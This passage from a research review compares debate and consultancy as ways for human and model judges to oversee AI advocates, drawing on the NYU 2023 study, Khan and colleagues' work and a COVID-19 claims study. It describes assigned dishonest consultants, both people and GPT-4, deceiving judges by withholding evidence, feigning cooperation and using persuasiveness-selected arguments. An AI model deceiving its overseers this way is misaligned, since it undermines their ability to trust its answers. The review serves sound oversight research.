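The freelancers who judged in 2022 were better than the Mechanical Turk workers, but the arguments didn't help them either. In 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University (NYU) used judges with far more practice. Most had competed in debate, and they met regularly to discuss their mistakes. The study was also the first to include consultancy, and it used both people and GPT-4 as advocates.

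### Nineteen people who argued and judged

The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation. All the undergraduates and three of the researchers had debated competitively for at least a year. The researchers chose them for their experience of arguing, whereas the 2022 freelancers had to do well in a trial of the judging task.

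Every participant both argued and judged, so judges had often argued the dishonest side in other debates and knew what that involved. Two or three people usually read each story and argued about it, and the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because the first session would have revealed some of the plot.

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so their incentive to do well was a leaderboard. Debaters had two leaderboards, one for those with the correct answer and one for those with the wrong answer. Under the scoring rule described earlier, each extra round lowered a judge's score by 0.05. Michael and colleagues kept this penalty small enough that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round that raised their confidence to 92%. A debater's score depended on the judge's final probability for their answer. Debaters had no penalty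 for length, since a debater who expected to lose might then have made weaker arguments to finish sooner.

Judges learned the correct answer as soon as each session ended. The group also held feedback sessions about the debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. By the time these became regular, the participants had judged many human debates, so they mostly discussed consultancy and GPT-4. Their advice to judges included:

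- Ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, or to quote from parts of the story that have not come up.
- Describe how the other answer might be true, because a consultant who tries to disprove this may get caught in a lie.
- Don't trust a consultant just because they answer politely and at length.
- Ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, since it may give away the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one.

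Consultants also received advice. A dishonest consultant could say the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or appear to cooperate if the judge became suspicious.

These judges had far more practice than those in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who each judged a single session. The team collected debates from February to August 2023, developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Judges therefore had less practice with consultancy than with debate, but more experience overall by the time they saw a consultancy, so it is hard to say which protocol the timing favoured.

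### Debate led only with human advocates

The study produced 413 judgments. People judged in all four conditions.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published totals runs from about zero to 21 points. Judges also needed to see less of the story in human debates, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in human consultancies.

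The last column of the table gives the judges' average scores. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, and only the judges of human debates did better than that on average. In human consultancies, judges were right about three times out of four but still averaged below −1. Long sessions and confident mistakes both lowered their scores. Judges were also overconfident in human debates when they felt surest. Answers to which they gave a probability of at least 95% were right 88% of the time.

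Most of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies came from dishonest consultants, who deceived the judge 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. A dishonest consultant couldn't simply refuse to answer questions, because the judge knew which answer the consultant was defending and would have taken silence as a sign of lying.

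With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could recognize a dishonest consultant from a clumsy lie or a good argument for the other side. When the consultant was honest, judges found no such sign but couldn't be sure they hadn't missed one.

GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted 127 characters of new evidence per round, out of a possible 500, compared with 362 in human debates. About 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges rated it much worse at responding to its opponent.

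The AI debate about "The Cool War", the spy story described earlier, shows the problem. Both debaters kept quoting the spy's "disturbance" remark, and each said it supported their own answer. The judge asked them to respond to each other, to summarise the plot and to use more of their quotation allowance. After seven rounds, the judge called the debate "circular" and chose the correct answer with 65% confidence. The human debate on the same question had ended at 99%.

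GPT-4's poor lying raised judges' accuracy in consultancy, and its poor use of evidence probably lowered their accuracy in debate. Together, these effects removed debate's lead, even though the judges came from the same group of people. This weakens the case for blaming judges whenever a study finds no gap between debate and consultancy. It also fits *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this and later research in which the lead author, Michael (2024), presented the result as evidence for using debate once AI systems can argue well, and warned that it came from only one kind of task.

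However, the evidence that the gap changed is weaker than it appears from the table. When GPT-4 was the advocate, debate was about two points behind consultancy, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points behind to 10 points ahead. The gap with human advocates differs from the gap with GPT-4 by 12 or 13 points, and a rough test of that difference gives p = 0.13. The mix of judges also varied between conditions, because people joined and left during the study and some worked faster than others. Khan and colleagues later found that debate was ahead with stronger AI advocates, but they also used different judges.

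### Mistakes that care could prevent

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate and human consultancy that a judge got wrong, and labelled the causes. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One mistake could have several causes, so the percentages for each format add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
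| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side encouraged a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped too early, after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
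| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |

Judges with experience of competitive debate could still be inattentive. In the human debate about "The Cool War", the judge at first favoured the wrong answer on the grounds that the honest debater had not mentioned arms, although that debater had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The judge recovered only because the debate continued and the debater could complain. In the next turn, the judge apologised: "not sure where I was mentally last week". Participants could take their turns whenever they liked, and a gap of several days probably contributed to the mistake.

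In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the judge stopped after one round and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The question was whether the narrator, a supremely logical being, felt any emotion about a killing. The honest debater quoted the narrator describing a tear on his cheek, but the judge thought the argument was weak and guessed that nothing better would follow. Under the scoring rule, another round would have been worthwhile if it had raised the judge's confidence by just four percentage points. Judges often stopped too early despite this incentive, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round, along with the scoring penalty, discouraged them from continuing.

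As an easy remedy, the researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round or after the judge changes sides. Judges stopped too early in eight of the 24 debates they got wrong. If another round had corrected all eight, accuracy in debate would have risen from 84% to about 90%. It would have corrected only three consultancies, raising accuracy there from 74% to 77%. The gap would have widened by about two points, as the careful-judge explanation predicts.

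That calculation leaves out the judges' most common mistake in consultancy, failing to get evidence from a dishonest consultant. Skilled questioning sometimes prevents this mistake, though patience alone may not. One consultancy was about the story "Muck Man", in which people can have their bodies altered to become "changelings". The judge had to identify the main benefit of doing this. The consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers, and after several rounds the judge was 75% convinced.

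The judge then asked to see the text between two passages that the consultant had quoted. It contained a law that let convicts replace every five years of their sentence with one year as a changeling. The judge eventually chose the correct answer, which was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Michael and colleagues describe this success as atypical, and expect such questioning to become harder when there is more evidence to search or the consultant is better at hiding it.

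If better judges could have extracted the evidence in even half of the 13 consultancies where this was a problem, accuracy in consultancy would have risen by about seven points, slightly more than debate would have gained from the extra rounds. So the error analysis doesn't establish that skill helps more in debate. Whether it does depends on how much judges can improve at questioning, the subject of much of the advice in the feedback sessions. The error labels are also matters of judgment, and the researchers assigned them knowing the correct answers, which makes a missed argument look more obvious than it did to the judge.

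A debate gives the judge evidence for both answers without any skilled questioning. Some of this benefit may not require the two sides to respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested "double consultancy", in which a judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers but never see each other's case. The judge was a language model trained partly on the NYU participants' decisions. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. The human judges in the NYU study may likewise have been more accurate with debate than with consultancy partly because they saw both sides.

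### Two judges who were never wrong

The judges differed in accuracy. Everyone in the top half was right in at least 90% of their human debates, and the two best were the researchers mentioned earlier, who were right in all 36 of theirs.

Luck probably explains some of this. There were only about eight human debates per participant on average. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would get four out of four right about half the time, so a score above 90% is weak evidence of skill for someone who judged only a few debates. The two perfect records are harder to attribute to luck, because two judges of that ability would get all 36 of their combined debates right only about one time in 500. However, these two stand out partly because they were the best of a larger group.

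Removing their 36 debates leaves 118, with an accuracy of between 79% and 80%. The 74% for consultancy still includes any sessions that these two people judged. A fair comparison has to remove those as well, so we can't conclude from these figures that the two produced about half of debate's lead.

If the two experienced debaters judged 20 of the 96 human consultancies and got 18 right, the other judges were right about 70% of the time, and the gap between debate and consultancy is still about 10 points when the two are excluded. If they got only 15 of the 20 right, the other judges' accuracy stays at 74% and the gap falls to about six points. One of the study's authors has said the two did comparatively worse outside human debate but gave no figures. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) have released the study's data, which should be enough to calculate the actual gap.

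### A model of judge skill

Michael and colleagues checked whether differences between judges could explain debate's lead by fitting a mixed-effects logit model. This kind of model estimates the effect of each condition while allowing every judge to be better or worse than average. It treats judges' skills as draws from a bell curve, so a perfect record over a few debates does not count as proof of perfect skill. The model is

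P(correct) = σ(b + c + u + v), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The terms inside the brackets add up to the log-odds of a correct answer, which σ converts into a probability.

- b is the starting point, estimated at 1.8.
- c is the effect of the condition. It is 0 for human debate, by definition, and an estimated −0.7 for human consultancy.
- u is a judge's general skill. It averages 0 and has a variance of 0.2.
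- v is how much better or worse the judge is in a particular condition than general skill would suggest. Its variance is 0.3 in human consultancy, and the model fixes it at 0 in human debate.

A judge of average skill has u = v = 0. In human debate, this judge's log-odds of answering correctly are 1.8, or odds of about six to one, which gives an accuracy of 86%. In human consultancy, the log-odds are 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, or odds of about three to one, which gives 75%.

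For other judges, the calculation uses the standard deviation, which measures spread and is the square root of the variance. In debate it is √0.2, or about 0.45. In consultancy both kinds of variation count, so it is √(0.2 + 0.3), or about 0.71. Adding or subtracting these amounts gives the following accuracies.

| Judge's position within each protocol | Human debate | Human consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
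| One standard deviation below average | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Average | 86% | 75% | +11 points |
| One standard deviation above average | 90% | 86% | +4 points |

Debate is ahead of consultancy in every row, as expected under the stable-ranking explanation. The gap shrinks as judges improve, whereas under the careful-judge explanation it should grow. On these figures, good judges can largely make up for the lack of an opponent by questioning the consultant well, and weak judges benefit most from a second advocate.

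But a row in the table doesn't describe the same judge in both protocols. Someone who is weak at judging debates may be average or good at judging consultancies, because v is separate from general skill. For a judge one standard deviation below average in debate, with no particular strength or weakness in consultancy, the model gives 80% in debate and 66% in consultancy, a gap of 14 points. For a similar judge one standard deviation above average, it gives 90% and 82%, a gap of eight points. The gap still narrows with skill, but much less than in the table.

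Even this narrowing comes from the form of the model. It subtracts the same 0.7 from every judge's log-odds, which changes accuracy less as accuracy approaches 100%. The model also rules out judges varying more in human debate than in human consultancy, because it allows extra variation only in consultancy, on top of the variation that both protocols share. Neither pattern is therefore good evidence against the careful-judge explanation.

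In the model, a judge is more accurate in consultancy than in debate if v is greater than 0.7. This would be true of about one judge in ten, so debate could still be better on average.

Judges varied most with AI consultants, where the extra variance was 2.8. On that estimate, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right 52% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average 97%. Perhaps some judges had learned how to get GPT-4 to reveal that it was defending a wrong answer, and others had not. But there were only 76 AI consultancies, about four per participant, so a few lucky or unlucky judges could have changed the estimate a lot.

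The main comparison is uncertain too. After allowing for differences between judges, Michael and colleagues found that human debate was significantly better than human consultancy, but the p-value was 0.0487, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This implies a 95% confidence interval for the consultancy effect from about −1.4 to almost 0. If an average judge is right 86% of the time in debate, the gap between debate and consultancy could be from almost nothing to 26 percentage points. The variances come from at most 19 judges and have no published margins of error, so the estimates for weak and strong judges are even less certain.

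## Screened annotators and language models judging the same questions

The New York University study had only one group of judges, so it couldn't show how other judges would have done with the same material. Khan and colleagues came closer to that comparison by giving the same 47 questions about QuALITY stories to trained annotators and to language models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate in each case. They ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo was one of the strongest models available. GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker models that also judged are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison between stronger and weaker judges is still useful.

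### Choosing annotators without an answer key

The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits judged 24 practice sessions on easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate* and saw the correct answer after each session. In the second week, they judged 24 sessions on hard questions about science-fiction stories and did not see the answers.

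The researchers then dropped nine of the 30 annotators without checking whose answers were correct. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other annotators and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as poor. They didn't use accuracy because anyone supervising an AI system on questions that people can't answer will have no answer key for choosing judges.

Ranking the annotators by accuracy afterwards gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. This is to be expected when most annotators are usually right, because the majority's answer is then a good substitute for the correct one. On questions that mislead most people, screening by agreement would remove the few annotators who answer correctly.

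The remaining 21 spent five weeks on seven batches of questions while the researchers tried out different prompts, models and argument lengths. They made 2,362 judgments, or about 112 each, compared with about 22 for the average participant over the whole New York University study. But the annotators had no feedback after their first week, so they had less opportunity to learn from their mistakes than the students and researchers in the New York University study, who learned the answer after every session.

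Debate was ahead of consultancy in every batch that included both protocols. It still won in the sixth batch, where the researchers gave consultants twice as many words per turn as debaters to check whether debate had been winning only because its transcripts were longer.

### A ten-point lead among people

In the main test, each annotator worked through all 47 questions, seeing each question under only one protocol but using every protocol at some point. Each annotator judged roughly as many debates as consultancies, unlike the judges at New York University. Every session lasted three rounds, which prevented annotators from stopping too early, a common mistake in the earlier study.

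The annotators made 953 judgments, which produced the 88% for debate and 78% for consultancy mentioned earlier. Without any arguments, they scored 60%.

Annotators were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the advocates between rounds (p = 0.048). Their accuracy in debate was the same either way, so the weaker second result suggests that they did better in consultancy when they could ask their own questions. GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in the finished transcripts. If the p-values come from an ordinary two-proportion test with about 240 judgments per protocol, they correspond to a lead of about 11 points with finished transcripts and six or seven points with live questioning.

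That would fit the evidence from New York University that questioning is the main skill in consultancy. But it is only a hint, because Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the static and interactive versions of either protocol.

### A wider lead among models

GPT-4-Turbo judged the same questions. The last column of the table gives the debate-consultancy gap.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text | Gap |
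|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (other readers) | +10 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | +22 points |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the question-only score for both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for GPT-4-Turbo. The model's wider gap between debate and consultancy therefore came from its smaller gain with a consultant.

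Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judge is imprecise because it comes from only 47 questions. A rough calculation gives a range from under 10 points to over 35, so chance could explain why the lead was larger than with human judges. The researchers repeated the comparison with several model judges on 400 questions, and debate beat consultancy with each of them. Stronger models were clearly more accurate than weaker ones on debates but only slightly more accurate on consultancies, so debate's lead grew as the judges improved.

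This is what the careful-judge explanation predicts, and it supports that explanation more strongly than anything in the 2022 or New York University results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also supports it. Its weakest model judge did better when two advocates worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

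However, people were more accurate than any of the models and had a smaller gap than GPT-4-Turbo, so the gap may be largest for judges of middling ability.

Part of the growth among models may come from the weakest judges guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo in particular often changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. They ran each judgment in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50% under both protocols.

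### Why the models gained so little from consultancy

Two features of the design may have kept the stronger models from doing better with a consultant.

All the model judges in the 400-question comparison read identical transcripts, in which GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. A better judge could weigh the answers more carefully but could not ask for more. The comparison therefore measured skill at reading but not at questioning, which probably matters more in consultancy.

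The consultant was also especially well suited to persuading GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the advocate wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Both sides had this help in debate, but in consultancy it mostly helped the dishonest side, because honest consultants were already convincing. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasiveness raised judge accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. One reason the annotators coped better may be that the arguments they faced were chosen to persuade a different judge.

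A small replication gives some idea of how much this mattered. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the same code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role but without selecting among candidate arguments. The judge scored 82.5% with debate and averaged 65% with consultancy (97.5% when the consultant was honest and 32.5% when the consultant was dishonest). Fleming's table gives the consultancy average as 57.5%, apparently through an arithmetic error. Debate's lead over consultancy was 17.5 points, smaller than the original 22, but 40 questions are too few to show that the difference is real.

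Those figures also show that the model accepted the consultant's answer in about five out of six sessions, including two-thirds of those in which the consultant was lying.

When the researchers extended the sessions to as many as six rounds, the model judges became more accurate in consultancy, possibly because repeated questioning made them less inclined to agree with the consultant. Extra rounds did not help in debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell noticeably after the second round. Longer sessions would probably have narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy with the same judges.

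Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments, later described a test that avoids the problem of tailored arguments. The team had GPT-4 judge the New York University transcripts, in which the arguments came from people. GPT-4 was more accurate on debates than on consultancies, and it agreed with the original human judges much more often on debates than on consultancies. This is the most direct comparison of judges in any of these experiments, because both read the same arguments. But Valentine gave no figures, and the transcripts included the human judges' remarks, which could have revealed their leanings to GPT-4.

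A model's skill as a judge also depended on its instructions, examples and training, so its name is only a rough guide to that skill. With the first instructions, a model judge gave invented quotations as much weight as verified ones, and more explicit instructions fixed this. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few debates with the correct answers raised its accuracy by up to six points, but doing the same did not raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates from the New York University study brought it up to the level of Claude 2.1.

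### Performance gap recovered

People and GPT-4-Turbo started from different question-only scores and had different upper limits, so raw accuracy isn't an ideal way to compare them. Khan and colleagues also used a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces it to work by Burns and colleagues in 2023, who wanted to know how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker model supplies its training labels. In debate experiments, it is the share of the distance between knowing nothing about the story and reading all of it that a protocol covers:

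PGR = (accuracy under the protocol − question-only accuracy) / (full-text accuracy − question-only accuracy)

For the annotators, the published figures give

- debate: (88 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 28/29, or about 97%
- consultancy: (78 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 18/29, or about 62%

For GPT-4-Turbo, they give

- debate: (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 28/44.5, or about 63%
- consultancy: (54 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 6/44.5, or about 13%

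On this measure, debate helped people nearly as much as reading the story would have. But the human figures depend on two weak reference points. The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, because annotators could not give a fresh answer to a question they had already judged. The 89% comes from the readers who tested QuALITY.

The 89% is almost certainly too low. When the researchers combined several annotators' verdicts on the same debate question, accuracy was as high as 98%, even though none of those annotators had read the story. The next table shows how the human results change under other assumptions.

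| Question-only accuracy | Full-text accuracy | PGR, debate | PGR, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (as published) | 89% (as published) | 97% | 62% |
| 50% | 89% | 97% | 72% |
| 70% | 89% | 95% | 42% |
| 60% | 98% | 74% | 47% |

With a more realistic upper limit, people recovered about three-quarters of the gap through debate, not far above GPT-4-Turbo's 63%. Their advantage in consultancy is much more robust, since they recovered at least three times as much as the model in every row.

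PGR can also mislead when used to compare models. In the 400-question comparison, stronger judges were slightly more accurate under consultancy but had lower PGR. Their PGR was lower because they also did better with the question alone and with the full text, and consultancy closed a smaller share of the gap between those two accuracies. Read alone, the lower PGR could wrongly suggest that stronger judges were easier to fool.

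### Differences among the annotators

The annotators were about as consistent with honest consultants as they were in debates, but they varied more with dishonest ones. If they were also right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, their 78% overall accuracy in consultancy implies about 68% with dishonest ones.

Luck would produce much of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that only some people have the skill to spot a dishonest consultant. Each annotator judged about 23 debates but only about 11 dishonest consultancies. If all 21 had been equally skilled, their scores would still have varied, with a standard deviation of about seven points in debate and about 14 points with dishonest consultants. Khan and colleagues did not test whether the actual spread was larger than this.

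The statistical model from New York University also estimated more variation between judges in consultancy than in debate, after allowing for luck. If that is right, replacing one group of annotators with another would change the consultancy score more than the debate score. The gap between the two scores could differ between studies because a few judges were good or bad at questioning consultants, even if everyone judged debates about equally well.

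### Several judges voting

Combining judges' verdicts also improved accuracy. The researchers had four to eight human judgments per question under each protocol and tried several ways of pooling them. The best methods gave more weight to confident annotators. With up to six votes, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Accuracy in consultancy rose by at most about 10 points and stayed below accuracy in debate.

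If annotators made their mistakes independently, a simple majority of five would be right about 99% of the time in debate and 93% in consultancy. The pooled verdicts in debate came close to that 99%, so there can be only a few of the 47 questions that most annotators got wrong. In consultancy, the pooled verdicts fell further below the expected 93%, which suggests that annotators tended to make mistakes on the same questions.

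Voting by people cancelled out careless reading and also combined evidence from different transcripts. Each annotator saw a newly generated transcript, so a good quotation missing from one debate could appear in another. In consultancy, some annotators judging a question had a consultant arguing for the correct answer and others had one arguing for the wrong answer, so pooling their verdicts combined evidence from both sides, much as a debate does. Khan and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit came from correcting judges' mistakes and how much from correcting advocates' mistakes.

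Voting helped models much less. Three votes from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy in debate from about 79% to 83%, and further votes added nothing. Three independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 89%, but repeated runs of one model tend to repeat its errors. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, as would happen if the model sided with the same dishonest consultants each time.

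A panel of people and a panel of copies of one model differ even if their individual members are equally accurate. Carro and colleagues later found a similar contrast when they combined judges' verdicts. A weighted vote significantly improved people's accuracy, but no method of combining verdicts did so for language models.

### What persuades people and models

An experiment with weaker debaters suggests that people and models respond to different things in an argument, whereas calling one judge more skilled than another assumes that they respond to the same things.

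The researchers had rated debaters by having models judge a tournament between them. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. The GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main test was rated 141. The researchers picked two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. On these ratings, the GPT-4-Turbo debater should beat Claude about 59% of the time, and Claude should beat GPT-3.5-Turbo about 69% of the time. With language models as judges, Claude's rating was closer to the strongest debater's than to the weakest's.

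The annotators then judged debates in which each weaker model argued against a copy of itself. They were clearly less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, and their accuracy was almost the same for the two weaker models, so Claude seems to have been about as useful a debater for human judges as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models find different things persuasive. The evidence is indirect, because the annotators never compared the two debaters directly and the questions differed from those in the main test.

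Model judges also differed from one another, mainly in how sharply they distinguished good debaters from bad ones. For example, when a strong version of Claude 2.1 debated the weakest version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the GPT-4-Turbo judge chose Claude's answer 87% of the time and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge chose it 71% of the time. The judges' verdicts were much more alike when the two debaters were close in strength.

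Annotators and GPT-4-Turbo also differed in how confident they were in their verdicts. Annotators tended to be underconfident in debates, although their form capped confidence at 95%. They were at least 75% confident after about two-thirds of finished debates, and in those cases they were right 94% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under both protocols, and sometimes gave opposite verdicts, each with more than 98% confidence, when the order of the answers was swapped. A supervisor could use the annotators' confidence to decide which answers to check again, but the model's confidence would be a poor guide.

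### Where the mistakes came from

The researchers read all 161 sessions in which an annotator chose the wrong answer, about 58 debates and 103 consultancies, and labelled the causes. A mistake could have more than one cause.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |
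| Judge misread the session or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Honest side chose its quotations badly | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |

In debates, mistakes were more often the advocates' fault than the judges'. Typically, the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the honest debater either failed to quote it or spent later rounds repeating old quotations. Eliminating every mistake in which the judge missed something would have raised accuracy in debate by only about three points, to 91%. Better quotations could have raised it by as much as eight points.

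More skilled judges could have improved accuracy more in consultancy than in debate. If judges had extracted the key evidence in every consultancy, accuracy could have risen by as much as 16 points, to about 94%, slightly above what perfect attention would have achieved in debate. Michael and colleagues had also found that judges failed to extract key evidence in about half of the consultancies they got wrong.

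A real judge can't be expected to find everything a consultant hides. The annotators often asked for contrary evidence and got none, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist. In the static sessions, they hadn't chosen the questions. But the calculation is evidence against the idea that care mainly helps in debates. These annotators were already careful enough that little of their remaining error in debate came from their own mistakes.

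### Evidence and argument

Since poor quotations caused most of the mistakes in debate, the judges may have needed quotations more than arguments. In a survey partway through the study, 81% of the annotators who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as judge by having advocates use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Arguments let the dishonest side make its evidence look better than it was.

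This resembles the 2022 results, in which judges did slightly better with extracts alone than with extracts and arguments. The judges and advocates were entirely different, so the similarity is hard to attribute to careless crowdworkers. The similarity is further evidence that debate helps on these questions largely because the advocates find evidence for the judge.

The researchers' early experiments also fit this account. Before turning to QuALITY, they tried debates on standard knowledge and reasoning tests, with nothing hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten tests than the best method of having the model answer alone. Debate also brought no improvement when GPT-4 debated and the less capable Claude 2 judged.

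Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too weak a judge to weigh the arguments. Valentine cautioned that the team had spent only a few weeks on these attempts. Experiments with newer judges have not settled whether the judge was the problem. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, which also had no hidden text, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.

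## Members of the public judging questions on which they hold beliefs

People who judge claims about vaccines or climate change usually already have an opinion, whereas people who judge questions about obscure stories start with almost none. An existing opinion affects how much evidence a judge needs to choose correctly. Groups of judges can therefore differ in their beliefs as well as in how well they weigh arguments.

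Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why this matters:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

Suppose the arguments in a debate favour the correct answer by three to one, and three judges all weigh them perfectly. A judge who gave the correct answer a 50% chance beforehand ends at 75%, and one who began at 80% ends at 92%. A judge who began at 20% ends at only 43%, and so picks the wrong answer despite weighing the arguments as well as the other two.

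Judges' beliefs can also change the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy. If judges are so sure of their answers that no argument moves them, they will be equally accurate under both protocols. Two studies compared debate with consultancy and recorded what members of the public believed before seeing any arguments.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges of COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used judges recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers looked for English speakers in the United States who were either for or against COVID-19 vaccines, and 650 people completed a survey about their views. The researchers shortlisted 158 of them for clear and consistent answers and for demographic balance, and kept 68. Half of the 68 held mainstream views, and the rest were skeptics who thought that the virus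 was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges had to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A general belief about masks is not enough to answer that question. Before seeing any arguments, mainstream judges were right only slightly more often than skeptical ones.

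OpenAI's GPT-4o played the advocates in both protocols. Sessions lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The advocates could cite web pages supporting each side, including misinformation, but the judges could not read these sources. After discarding incomplete and unusually quick sessions, the researchers had 448 for each protocol.

| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
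|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 points |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 points |
| Skeptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 points |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 points |
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.3 points |

The study's abstract describes debate's leads of 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptical judges as improvements. These figures are the differences in judges' final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself improved both groups' answers by about seven points.

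The gaps differ because mainstream judges became less accurate in consultancy, while skeptical judges became more accurate. The researchers published results by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed with the consultant at the start. Combining these results gives the judges' final accuracy with consultants who were right and with those who were wrong.

| Judges | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
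|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 29% |
| Skeptical | 82% | 47% |

Both groups usually accepted a correct consultant, but skeptical judges rejected a wrong one much more often. Perhaps people who distrust official advice about a pandemic are also slower to trust an AI adviser, though the study did not test this.

The evidence that belief changes the gap is weak. The 4.7-point gap among skeptical judges could easily be due to chance. The paper gives p = 0.2 in the text but p < 0.01 in a figure caption. The text appears to be correct, since a calculation from the published totals gives a range from about 4 points in consultancy's favour to 14 in debate's. The researchers also tested whether the protocol's effect depended on belief, using a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person, and found no significant difference (p = 0.13).

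Judges' confidence in their first answer may matter more than which side they were on. Debate led consultancy by about 20 points among judges whose initial confidence was below 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, by 10 points among those with moderate confidence, and by 7 points among the most confident. This is consistent with firm beliefs limiting the effect of either protocol.

### A change of judges between protocols

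Differences between the judges may explain some of the gap between debate and consultancy in the COVID-19 results. The researchers ran all the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these judges had also practised on similar claims.

The two groups were about equally accurate before they saw any arguments, so the selected judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, but selection is unlikely to explain the whole 10-point lead. If the 17 judges who left had judged a quarter of the consultancies, they would have had to score about 30% for the other 51 to be as accurate in consultancy as in debate. If the 17 had instead scored 50%, the other 51 would still have been about seven points more accurate in debate.

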